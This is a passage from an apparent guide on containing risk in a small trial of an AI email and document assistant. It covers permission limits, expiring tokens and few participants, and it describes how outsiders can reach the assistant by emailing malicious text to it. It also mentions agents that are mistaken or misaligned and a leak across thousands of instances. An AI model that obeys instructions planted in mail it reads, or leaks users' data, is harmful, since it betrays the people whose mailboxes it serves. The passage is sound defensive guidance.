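Limiting an agent's permissions also reduces the harm from threats the team hasn't found. OpenAI says in its guidance for businesses that use agents that authorisation controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned". An office assistant without permission to delete mail can't delete any, even in an attack that nobody has invented yet.

For a first trial, the developers could give the assistant copies of a few folders instead of whole mailboxes, let it read but not change the document index, and use tokens that expire when the trial ends. They should also be able to cancel every token at once. They can set up these limits in a day or two, and ordinary software enforces them.

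Limiting the number of users makes a leak easier to contain. If the assistant leaks the data of ten colleagues in a trial, the team can phone all ten and replace every copy of the software that afternoon. OpenClaw's maintainers could not do this when more than 21,000 instances were running. In a small trial, someone can also read the logs each day, which soon becomes impossible with thousands of users.

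But a small trial doesn't limit the number of attackers, because anyone who knows a participant's address can send the assistant an email. The choice of participants also matters, since one director's mailbox may contain more secrets than a hundred others. The developers can deal with both problems by inviting people whose mail is less sensitive and letting the assistant read only messages from inside the company. That removes most text written by strangers, although a colleague might still forward a malicious message.

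Such limits can reasonably replace a deeper analysis while they last. They are a poor substitute if the prototype has to pay invoices or answer customers to be worth testing, because the test then requires the dangerous ability. A trial without incidents is also weak evidence of security, since two quiet weeks among ten colleagues may only mean that nobody attempted an attack.

The limits are most likely to fail when the trial goes well. A manager asks for access, someone wants the assistant to answer a client directly, and the team extends the tokens for another month. Each step seems small but changes something the developers relied on when they accepted the risks in their table. If the threat model lists the limits and who can lift them, a request to let the assistant answer clients is also a request to review the table's first row.
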